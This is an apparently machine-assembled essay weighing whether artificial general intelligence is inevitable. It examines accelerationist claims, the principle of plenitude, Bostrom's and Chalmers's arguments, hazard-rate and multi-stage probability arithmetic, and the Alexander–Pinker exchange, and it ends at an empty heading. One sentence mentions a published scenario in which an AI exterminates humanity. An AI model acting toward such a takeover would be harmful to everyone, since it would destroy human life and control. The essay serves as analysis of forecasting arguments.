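# Is Artificial General Intelligence Inevitable?

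## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and many people in and outside those companies believe that somebody will eventually succeed, whatever anyone decides now. They reason that AGI is possible and technology keeps advancing, so it will come. Others disagree because people choose which technologies to build, and have sometimes chosen not to build one.

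Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the claim briefly in 2019. Over dinner with the reporter Cade Metz, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, he compared the company to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. He then paraphrased the project's leader, Robert Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." In the New York Times profile *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, Metz (2023; reprinted in NZ Herald, 2023) adds that Altman believes AI will happen one way or another.

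Effective accelerationists go further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their movement, e/acc, as promoting fast, unconstrained technological development, especially in AI, to solve global problems. The e/acc manifesto likens progress to a ratchet that turns only one way. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés reports that the manifesto treats technocapitalism as an engine nobody can stop, and quotes its line that "going back is not an option."

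The movement's founding notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), try to base this on physics. (Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google.) The notes start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. In their view, evolution is a special case of this process, intelligence is a version that works on a shorter timescale, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that steers energy towards the growth of civilisation. They conclude that higher intelligence prevails because it finds more resources.

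Even if every step of that argument holds, it establishes only a tendency. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says higher forms of intelligence are "naturally statistically favored", which is a claim about odds over an unstated period, and nothing in the physics singles out this planet or this century. The notes also warn that over-regulation slows progress, and Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's wish "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", its name for where the acceleration leads. If the singularity were inevitable, its probability would already be one and nobody could raise it. An accelerationist could answer that the movement only wants to bring the date forward. That would be consistent with inevitability, but the movement would then have to stop describing its aim as raising a probability.

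In *On Inevitability* (31 August 2026), Borretti objects to appeals to historical necessity on different grounds. He argues that the same trend lines extend into several mutually exclusive futures, so they can't make any one of them necessary. He mentions transhumanism and mind uploading as alternatives. Uploading is an awkward example, since an uploaded mind would itself be a human-level intelligence running on a machine, but the general point still holds.

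### Does human choice settle the matter?

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to Altman and the accelerationists in 2025 that no technology is inevitable, not even one as tempting as AGI. He argued that technology results from deliberate human choices, and that people can reshape the powerful forces acting on those choices, as they have before. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University, makes much the same case on a Carnegie Council podcast. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies it to Altman's writing, arguing that when he describes AGI as a place humanity was already heading, he presents the decisions of specific firms and investors as a historical logic that no one chose.

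Scholars call the disputed doctrine technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. The paper rejects this view for much of human history, arguing that institutions and interests help steer technologies.

That may well be right, but it isn't enough to establish Lovely's conclusion, because free choices can still be predictable. No law of nature compels anyone to have a child next year, but we can be sure somebody will, because billions of people make that choice separately and no plausible event would change all their minds. A believer in inevitability can accept that humans decide whether to build AGI and still argue that, with enough people deciding for long enough, some group will choose to build it. The dispute therefore depends on how many people have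 the power to build AGI, and on what could change their minds or stop them.

### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Each part of the definition of AGI affects the answer. "Cognitive" excludes physical work, so AGI in this sense doesn't need a robot body. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to a similar definition partly because it leaves out physical work. "Capable humans" sets the level of ability required. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires nearly the same level, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures AI systems with the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people, on a scale where 100% means AGI.

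Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses the term more strictly, for AI that is autonomous as well as general-purpose and smarter than humans. The difference matters for systems that answer questions but pursue no goals of their own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses these systems under their usual name, oracles. A good enough oracle would count as AGI on the definition used here but not on Aguirre's.

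Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. If superintelligence is inevitable, then so is AGI, since anything that far exceeds the best humans can also match capable ones. But AGI could be inevitable even if superintelligence is not. Much of Borretti's essay concerns superintelligence, and a reason to think people will refuse to build superintelligence is not necessarily a reason to think they will stop short of AGI.

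Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. In training, developers use large amounts of data to adjust the system's internal numbers. Running the system means using it after training. Both take chips, electricity and money, so the development of machine intelligence depends partly on electricity generation.

Whether AGI is still a future event depends on how it is defined, as GPT-4 shows. OpenAI released the model in 2023. In a paper titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues reported that it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits them with making explicit the claim that large language models show a form of general intelligence. A reader who accepts that claim and thinks a form of general intelligence is enough would conclude that AGI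 arrived in 2023, so there is nothing left to predict.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) requires AGI to be able to do nearly all valuable human work cheaply. GPT-4 fell far short of this. Even a far better system would fail if it did every job well but cost ten times the human wage, so under this definition the price of chips and electricity matters as much as any discovery. Depending on the definition, someone assessing GPT-4 in 2023 could conclude that AGI had already arrived or that it almost certainly would not arrive within twenty years.

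The well-educated-adult standard falls between these. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems in a 2025 study did not meet it because their abilities were too uneven, with strong knowledge but seriously weak long-term memory. Whether newer systems meet it is still disputed.

### Three readings of "inevitable"

The other word in the claim is just as loose. Someone who calls AGI inevitable may mean that people will build it at some time or other, that they will build it within a stated number of years, or that they will build it provided certain conditions hold. A little notation keeps these apart. Let T be the number of years from now until somebody first builds AGI, and let T be infinite if nobody ever does. Then:

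- Eventual inevitability: P(T < ∞) = 1.
- Dated inevitability, for some number of years n: P(T ≤ n) = 1.
- Conditional inevitability, for some set of conditions C: P(T < ∞ | C) = 1.

In ordinary speech, calling AGI inevitable usually means that its probability is very close to one, not exactly one. Anyone who claims that AGI will arrive by a certain date is also claiming that it will arrive eventually, but people can make the second claim without committing to a date. A claim that AGI will arrive if certain conditions are met leaves open how likely those conditions are.

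Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose later maxim was that if it can happen, it will, claimed in 1983 that the technological singularity would eventually arrive. The singularity is a point at which accelerating progress becomes something like a vertical line. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the first published assertion of its inevitability to Vinge. According to the paper, he thought its arrival was more certain than the process behind it, which nobody could yet predict and which was "not important." An eventual claim like this is very hard to test because every year without AGI is compatible with it.

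Borretti thinks it is misleading to call AGI inevitable in the sense that it will happen eventually, because almost anything will happen over the entire future of humanity. Human extinction is also inevitable on that scale, if only because of thermodynamics. He objects to the argument that because machines will surely outthink us in a million years, we may as well build superintelligence today. He compares this to arguing that a person who will die someday might as well die now.

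He is right that the inference fails as it stands. It needs another premise, that waiting gains nothing. People who argue this way often have such a premise in mind, which is that rivals will build AGI anyway. But that premise is about the coming years, and the million-year forecast doesn't support it.

Borretti proposes the term "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, to make the claim testable. For example, someone might call AGI 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. He denies both because AI development is too concentrated. By his count there are in effect two frontier companies, both in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward. They draw on a small pool of researchers who move between employers and follow the same methods in the same years. By contrast, Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons,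 and even North Korea managed to build them. He thinks it would have been easier to argue back then that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable than it is to argue the same of AGI now.

This affects how many people have to say no. If the number is small, the comparison with billions of would-be parents fails. But the count of two is generous to his argument, since he also says that China is in the race. Concentration also shows only that a few governments could stop AGI within five or ten years. That refutes the claim that nobody could prevent AGI by a given date, but not the more modest forecast that nobody will.

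*Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a forum post from about 2021, also shows the difference between claiming that AGI will arrive by a certain date and claiming that it will arrive eventually. The writer considers AGI almost inevitable within a decade or two, but tries to argue the other side. One suggestion is that halving spending on AI could delay AGI from 2030 to 2060. The figures are illustrative, with no calculation behind them, but a thirty-year delay would make any forecast of AGI in the 2030s wrong without contradicting the claim that it will arrive eventually.

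Altman has also made a conditional claim, about technology in general. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a bigger technological wave than any before was certain to come, unless the world "gets destroyed in a very short term". He allowed only that one exception. A similar claim about AGI would assume that the research works, that the world can afford it and that nobody stops it. A speaker who allowed for every exception would be saying only that AGI will come unless something prevents it, which nobody would dispute.

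### The five conditions

A useful conditional claim therefore has to name its conditions. Five of them cover the ground:

1. AGI is physically possible. This fails if some part of human cognition depends on something that no machine could reproduce.
2. Research continues. This fails if war, economic collapse, extinction or plain loss of interest ends the work before it succeeds.
3. The research reaches human level. This fails if every line of work that people pursue levels off at a ceiling below that of capable humans.
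4. Energy and materials suffice. This fails if building or running AGI takes more electricity, chips, data or money than the world can supply.
5. Nobody durably stops it. This fails if governments, or the developers themselves, impose a halt that holds.

AGI arrives only if all five conditions hold, so the chance that it arrives is the product of each condition's chance of holding given that the earlier ones do. If each chance is 90%, the product is about 59%. If each is 98%, the product is about 90%, which is high but still some way from inevitable. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Each chance has to take the earlier conditions into account because the conditions affect one another. A shortage of electricity could drive investors away and end the research. A run of striking results could bring in more money or frighten a government into a ban.

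What people believe about the fifth condition can help make it true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, drew on the same belief to argue that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. This reasoning is circular. AGI is inevitable only if nobody stops it, so a legislator can't cite its inevitability as the reason nobody will. But the argument may still work politically, because a legislature that thinks a pause is hopeless won't attempt one.

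### What someone who denies inevitability is claiming

To deny that AGI is inevitable is to say that at least one of the five conditions might fail, so the probability of AGI is below one. This is a weaker claim than saying that AGI is impossible, which would put the probability at zero. A person can think AGI 95% likely and still deny that it is inevitable, and may care a great deal about the other 5%.

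Denying that AGI is inevitable also doesn't imply that it is far off. Borretti finds it reasonable to think machines can do the brain's work better, faster and more cheaply, and he says AI systems are gaining capabilities much faster than humans are. Aguirre describes systems that begin to match and exceed humans across many cognitive domains, and he wants to close the "gates" to AGI for that reason. Someone could also consistently expect no AGI before 2080 and still think it inevitable. The imaginary critic in *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable* disputes both the date and the inevitability, suggesting 2080 or some other later year and arguing that changes in society could greatly slow or even halt progress.

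## Why being possible is not the same as going to happen

Altman said that technology happens because it is possible, but we can't infer that most things will happen just because they can. Nothing in physics stops someone from walking backwards from Lisbon to Vladivostok, but that is no reason to expect it. People who believe AGI is inevitable therefore need a principle that explains why the inference works for AGI when it doesn't work in general. Philosophers, physicists and futurists have proposed several very different ones.

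### The principle of plenitude

The most sweeping claim linking possibility to inevitability is the principle of plenitude, the doctrine that every genuine possibility becomes real at some time. Arthur Lovejoy, the historian of ideas who named it, traced it in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) from Plato's cosmology through medieval Christian thought to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century metaphysics. Lovejoy thought Aristotle rejected the principle, since Aristotle denies in the *Metaphysics* that everything possible must actually exist. But the philosopher Hintikka argued in *Aristotelian Infinity* that Aristotle accepted it in some form and used it.

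*How to save Aristotle from modal collapse* (2013) explains that, on Hintikka's reading, the principle of plenitude covers an infinity of time. It therefore doesn't guarantee that something possible will happen within the lifetime of a civilisation, even one that lasts a million years. The paper also points out that if plenitude is true, everything becomes necessary. A statement with a date in it, such as "it rained in Athens on the first day of 300 BC", is either true at all times or true at none. If it is never true, plenitude makes it impossible. If it is always true, its denial is never true, so the denial is impossible and the rain was necessary.

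This makes plenitude useless as an argument for AGI. If nobody ever builds AGI, a believer in plenitude has to conclude that it was never a genuine possibility. To apply the principle, she would first have to know that AGI is possible in this demanding sense. The human brain shows that physics permits general intelligence, but not that AGI is possible in this sense.

Aristotle himself gives an apparent counterexample in *On Interpretation*. A cloak may wear out before anyone cuts it up, even though someone could have cut it while it lasted.

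Plenitude still has defenders. In 2025 the astrophysicist Tom Murphy published on his blog, Do the Math, an email exchange with an unnamed fellow astrophysicist who objected to his doubts about settling space. The correspondent held that everything the laws of nature do not forbid will happen, and called it "the extreme of hubris" to say now that something physics allows will never happen in 10¹⁰⁰ years. The correspondent also argued that some of our ancestors, about 3.2 million years ago, must have thought walking on two legs was a delusional fantasy. Murphy replied that this example picks out one thing that did happen and ignores the millions of imagined things that never did.

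Murphy's main counterexample is a digital photograph. A 2,000 by 1,500 image has 3 million pixels, and each 24-bit pixel can be any of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, colours. Multiplying 2²⁴ by itself 3 million times gives about 10 to the power of 21.7 million possible images. A machine that produced one image every nanosecond for 100 trillion years, his generous figure for how long stars will shine, would make about 3 × 10³⁰ images. Almost all the images that physics allows would still never exist. (Murphy first gave the number of possible images as 10¹⁵⁵ because he mistakenly raised the number of pixels to the 24th power. His correction has the right total but misstates the number of pixels as 6 million.)

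The correspondent answered that the lifetime of this universe doesn't matter, because there is probably an infinitely old multiverse in which 10¹⁵⁵ is as small as 1. Murphy replied that he was concerned with humans on Earth. The same reply works for AGI, because people who ask whether it is inevitable want to know what will happen here, not in another universe.

The photographs refute plenitude for any finite stretch of time. They don't show that AGI is unlikely, because a single image is one exact arrangement of pixels that nobody is looking for, whereas many different machines would count as AGI and people are trying to build one. Photographs of cats are a fairer comparison. They are also a tiny share of all possible images, nearly all of which look like static, and a random generator would almost certainly not produce one before the stars burned out. People have taken enormous numbers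 of them because they like cats and know how to photograph them. In one respect the comparison is too favorable to AGI, because nobody can be sure yet how to build it.

Another of Murphy's examples comes closer: a literal castle in the sky, held up by rockets, jets and propellers. Physics allows it and many designs would work, so it is also a broad target. It will probably never exist, because nobody wants it enough to pay for it. Plenty of people do want AGI and are paying for it, but anyone who argues from their effort that AGI is inevitable has to explain why the effort will last and why it will succeed.

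### Vinge, Deutsch and Bostrom on technology

Vinge (1993) made an argument of this kind in *Technological Singularity*, a paper he first presented at a NASA symposium. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," where the Singularity begins with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He argued that competition would bring it about even if every government were terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

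That is a claim about how people behave, and evidence about bans and rivalries could count for or against it. It also applies only if the Singularity "can" happen, which Vinge did not take for granted. He wrote that maybe it won't. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to continue it. His "can" therefore covers whether engineers are able to reach the goal as well as whether physics permits it. Someone who expects research to stall below human level could accept the maxim and still deny that AGI is coming.

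Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That period hasn't ended as of late 2026, but the maxim doesn't depend on it. The maxim also isn't strictly about AGI. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including biological improvement of the human mind, which could bring about the Singularity without anyone building a machine that matches a capable human.

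The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that whatever the laws of physics permit is achievable, given the right knowledge. This leaves open whether people will ever get that knowledge. Deutsch thinks AGI should be achievable, according to *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024). But he thinks it first needs a breakthrough in philosophy that explains how humans come up with explanations and criticise them. He wrote in 2012 that expecting AGI without that understanding is "like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough." A reader could agree with all of this and still doubt that the breakthrough will ever come.

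The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a conditional forecast in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease."

The idea behind it is that the order in which people pursue research affects when a capability arrives but not whether it does. Bostrom argues that if nobody funds some line of work but science in general keeps advancing, either somebody will reach the same capability by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This is a serious reason to think that a loss of interest in AGI might not be final, since a project that needs a trillion dollars in one century might need only a small laboratory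 in a later one.

Bostrom insists that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be consistent with physics and material constraints, yet too difficult to develop however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research in general continues. For example, a permanent ban on AGI while all other science continued would meet the conjecture's condition that research goes on, but make the conjecture false. So nobody can cite the conjecture as evidence that a ban won't hold or that research will reach human level, because it assumes both.

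The conjecture also depends on what counts as an important basic capability. AGI looks like a strong candidate, since Bostrom lists whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence among the fundamental questions about humanity's future. But if the capabilities that matter are curing diseases or proving theorems, a collection of specialised systems might provide them, and the conjecture could be true even if AGI is never built.

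Some popular statements drop these qualifications. An early version of *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the EA Forum's effective altruism wiki, kept Bostrom's wording. A later version attributes to him the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, so long as development continues. That would include the castle in the sky. Bostrom allows that a person might find the general idea plausible without thinking the conjecture strictly true.

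### Chalmers and "absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers offers the most careful of these arguments in *The Singularity* (2010). He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a slightly lower bar than the capable humans in the definition of AGI. He argues that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", and that superintelligence will follow. By "before long" he means within centuries.

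He gives two main arguments for the first step. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. If this second argument works, it also counts against Deutsch's skyscraper comparison, because no one understood intelligence when evolution produced it. Chalmers concedes that an opponent could say evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

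Both arguments establish only that people will have the capacity to build AI. To conclude that they will build it, Chalmers relies on a principle, stated in a footnote, that someone with the capacity to do a thing, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. A defeater is anything that keeps people who have the capacity to build AI from building it. It may be disinclination, active prevention or a disaster such as nuclear war.

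A critic at the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), who had heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. On that reading the argument is nearly empty, because it amounts to the claim that AI will come unless something prevents it. The critic also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI. In the published paper, Chalmers answers both complaints by defining his terms and stipulating that not everything that would prevent AI counts as a defeater. A war that ended the research would count, so it wouldn't refute his argument, but if researchers worked for centuries in good conditions and failed, there would be no defeater and his premise would be false.

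Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources might count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as proof that people never had the capacity. He says this makes little difference to his purposes, but it matters for whether AGI is inevitable. If a lack of electricity is a defeater, his argument assumes there will be enough; otherwise, he needs to give a reason to think so.

He doesn't claim that defeaters are improbable, but he finds it far from obvious that any will occur. He thinks the most likely kind is a lack of motivation to build AI, or a motivation to prevent it. He put the probability of human-level AI arriving before 2100 at only "somewhere over one-half". In a reply to him, Prinz (2013) called superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable", because its likelihood depends on how likely defeaters are. Neither philosopher offers a way to work that out, but it can be done with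 simple mathematics.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that nobody has built AGI by the start of some year. The chance that somebody builds it during that year is the hazard rate. Adding up the hazard rates over the next n years gives the cumulative hazard, H(n). With T again standing for the number of years until somebody first builds AGI, the chance that it arrives within n years is:

P(T ≤ n) = 1 − exp(−H(n))

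Here exp(−H) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. The formula comes from multiplying together each year's chance that AGI does not arrive. At 3% a year, the chance of no AGI is 0.97 for one year and 0.97 raised to the power 100, or 4.8%, for a hundred years. The formula gives 5.0% because it spreads the hazard evenly through each year.

The formula needs adjusting if a foreclosing event could occur, meaning one after which nobody can ever build AGI, such as human extinction or a ban that is never lifted. If such an event came first, AGI would be like Aristotle's cloak, which could have been cut up but wore out before anyone did so. The rates in the following table are illustrations, not estimates.

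| Yearly chance of AGI | Yearly chance of a foreclosing event | AGI within 100 years | AGI ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, constant | none | 95% | 100% |
| 3%, constant | 1%, constant | 74% | 75% |
| 5% at first, shrinking by 5% of itself each year | none | 63% | 63% |
| 5% at first, then 1/(20 + t) after t years | none | 83% | 100% |
| 5% at first, then 1/(20 + t) after t years | 1%, constant | 68% | 70% |

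The top row is what many people have in mind when they call AGI inevitable. The chance of AGI is modest but the same every year, so the chance that it eventually happens approaches certainty as the years pass. Plenitude is right to this extent, since anything with a constant chance above zero will happen in infinite time, provided nothing ends the trials.

A small yearly chance of an event that permanently prevents AGI changes this. If the yearly chance is 3% for AGI and 1% for such an event, the chance that AGI comes first is 3/(3 + 1), or about 75%. Waiting longer makes it more likely that one of them has happened, but doesn't change the odds of which comes first. For AGI to have a 99% chance of coming first, the yearly chance of the preventing event would have to be 1/99 of the yearly chance of AGI. With a 3% yearly chance of AGI, that is about one in 3,300.

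In the third row, nothing rules out AGI, but the hazard shrinks over time, perhaps because researchers try the most promising ideas first or because funding and interest decline. The hazard never reaches zero, but its yearly values add up to at most 1, so the probability that AGI is ever built is at most 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. In more than a third of such futures, nobody ever builds AGI, even though it remains possible.

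The hazard in the fourth row also shrinks, to 2.5% after twenty years and 1% after eighty, but slowly enough that the sum grows without limit. The chance of AGI therefore approaches 100%, while in the third row it levels off at 63%. Yet after twenty years the chance is 50% in the fourth row and 47% in the third, so two decades of experience would do little to show which row was right. Confidence about the very long run therefore depends on how the hazard behaves in centuries for which nobody has data.

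A forecaster can arrive at the fourth row naturally. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance of AGI is constant but doesn't know its size, and her average guess is 5%. Each year without AGI should make her lower that guess. If she spreads her belief over the possible values in one standard way, her average guess after t years without AGI is exactly 1/(20 + t). She ends up certain that AGI will eventually arrive only because she gave no weight to the possibility that the yearly chance is zero. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI is beyond human reach, the most she can assign to AGI ever arriving is 95%.

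AGI is therefore nearly certain only if the cumulative hazard keeps growing and no competing event has a serious chance of preventing it first. Bostrom's argument that neglected routes become easy gives good reason to think the hazard won't shrink away while science continues. But the argument doesn't cover competing events, and his condition that development efforts continue sets one kind of them aside.

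A depression or a temporary moratorium lowers the hazard for a time without foreclosing anything. If no foreclosing event can happen, a thirty-year pause doesn't change the chance that AGI eventually arrives. But suppose work stops for thirty years in the second row of the table, while the 1% yearly chance of foreclosure continues. The chance that no foreclosing event happens during the pause is 74%, so the chance that AGI ever arrives falls from 75% to 56%. People who say that a pause would only postpone AGI assume that nothing irreversible could happen in the meantime.

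### Multiplying the five conditions

The hazard model divides the uncertainty by year. Another method divides it by condition. Multiplying five chances of 90%, as in the earlier example, gives only 59%. To reach 99% overall, each condition would need a chance of about 99.8%. That is a demanding standard, though some people think the method exaggerates how demanding it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for underestimating an outcome's probability by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. The blogger jefftk quotes his argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky says people use the probability of each stage taken by itself, when they should use its probability given that every earlier stage succeeded. Even people who know this don't revise their estimates enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.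 People also forget that several routes may lead to the same result. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic may be tempted to list enough stages to make almost anything look improbable.

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%, which is roughly the result of giving him a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*). One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but using 50% for every stage was a poor assumption. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fifth should go up.

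Yudkowsky also criticised an estimate by jefftk of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Jefftk replied that his probabilities were conditional, as the method requires, and that he could see only one serious route to revival. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and treated that as a reason to trust such predictions less. But he defended the method as better than guessing the overall chance directly, and pointed out that businesses use it to predict how many people will get through each step towards a purchase. Those businesses can count their customers at every step, though, whereas nobody has a record of civilisations that tried to build AGI.

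*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* shows both what the method can do and how sensitive it is. The paper multiplies ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and gets 0.4%. It acknowledges that a ten-factor framework "is almost fated to produce low odds", but answers two of Yudkowsky's objections. It argues that its steps are generic enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that its probabilities take the earlier steps into account, sometimes by a lot. A world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, which raises the odds. The odds also fall because governments would react to machines that threaten jobs and national security, increasing the danger of war and leading to heavier regulation.

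So success at one stage can make success at the next either more or less likely. Trump's early successes made his later ones more likely, but success in AI research could make a ban more likely. The critics are right that conditional probabilities differ from unconditional ones, but that doesn't mean they are always higher.

The choice of stages matters at least as much. Three of the ten concern cheap robots, running costs below $25 an hour, and mass production of chips and power. The paper's strict definition of AGI requires these stages, but a looser one wouldn't. Removing them while keeping the other estimates the same raises the result from 0.4% to about 9%. The deadline accounts for much of the remaining chance of failure, since a depression that delays AGI until 2050 counts as a failure in this calculation even though AGI still arrives.

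The objection can give only limited help to someone who thinks AGI is inevitable. Suppose each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59%. If they are as closely linked as possible, all the failures fall in the same 10% of futures, and the chance is 90%. If no two conditions ever fail together, the failures take up half of all futures, and the chance is 50%. Correlation can therefore change the answer a lot, but it can't raise it above the chance of the least likely condition. Someone who gives a lasting ban a 10% chance can't put the chance of AGI above 90%, however the conditions are related.

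Having several routes to AGI makes it less likely that a technical failure will prevent it. Chalmers mentions brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. If these were four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded, so the stalling of one method is a weak reason to expect research as a whole to stall. But extinction or a broad enough ban would end all four.

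## Whether continued progress must reach human level

Most people who expect AGI think AI will keep improving, and infer that it must at some point become as capable as a person. On this view, reaching human level requires only that research continue, and doesn't depend on one brilliant idea.

### "Any progress is enough"

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk that the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. Harris says that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is inevitable must find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

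1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans don't stand on a peak of intelligence, and probably aren't anywhere near one.

He supports the first assumption by pointing out that brains are only atoms, yet they think flexibly across many domains. A few people reject the assumption, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no computation could reproduce. But even on Penrose's view the brain is a physical object, so an engineer might build another object that uses the same physics.

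Harris bases the second assumption on the value of intelligence. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand economies, so he expects them to improve their machines if they can. He thinks only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could stop them permanently. He leaves out a lasting ban and assumes there will be enough electricity and chips.

The third assumption matters mainly for superintelligence. Harris imagines a spectrum of intelligence from a chicken through ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann, and says the spectrum very likely extends much further. AGI doesn't require intelligence beyond the human range, because it only has to match capable humans, who already exist.

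His conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. He says the rate of progress doesn't matter "because any progress is enough to get us into the end zone," but that is false if the gains shrink fast enough. In American football, the source of his metaphor, some penalties move the ball half the distance to the goal line. A team that advanced only by such penalties would keep moving forward but never score.

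Harris could reply that by continued improvement he means improvement that doesn't fade like this. But then his second assumption is that machines will keep improving until they reach human level, which is what he needs to prove.

### Alexander's letter to Pinker

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument from the record of recent AI systems. In September 2026 he challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and put his case in writing. Alexander replied with his own letter.

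Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to an omniscient superintelligence.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He accepts that progress will eventually flatten out, but says "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human level.

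Alexander also thinks intelligence behaves more like a single quantity than Pinker allows. The models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a human. Although AI's abilities are uneven, he expects even the weakest of them to pass human level if improvement continues.

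Pinker's past predictions don't support his case. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more intelligent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in September 2026 that he had since admitted underestimating how capable language models would become.

His argument is also weaker against AGI than against superintelligence. People are good at some problems and not others, and they too have to learn about the world by observation and experiment. These limits may rule out omniscience, but they can't explain why a machine would be unable to do what people already do. Pinker is really arguing against omniscient machines that end the world, and he returns to them in a longer reply. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with the scenario in "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI exterminates humanity in 2030.

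Alexander's argument is stronger, but having no reason to put the ceiling at any particular point does not show that it is above human level. His argument works better as a claim about odds. Suppose present systems are at half of human level, and their ceiling could be anywhere up to a hundred times their current level, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. That range contains about 6.6 doublings, and human level is one doubling away, so the chance that the ceiling is below human level is about 15%. If present systems are at 90% of human level, the chance is about 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning. But the calculation shows why his argument gets stronger as AI approaches human level, and why it still can't establish that AI will get there.

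One possible reason to expect a ceiling near human level is that language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may not be able to surpass the writers. But developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go in 2017 without studying human games. Even a ceiling at the writers' level would be high enough for AGI.

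### Why steady improvement proves little

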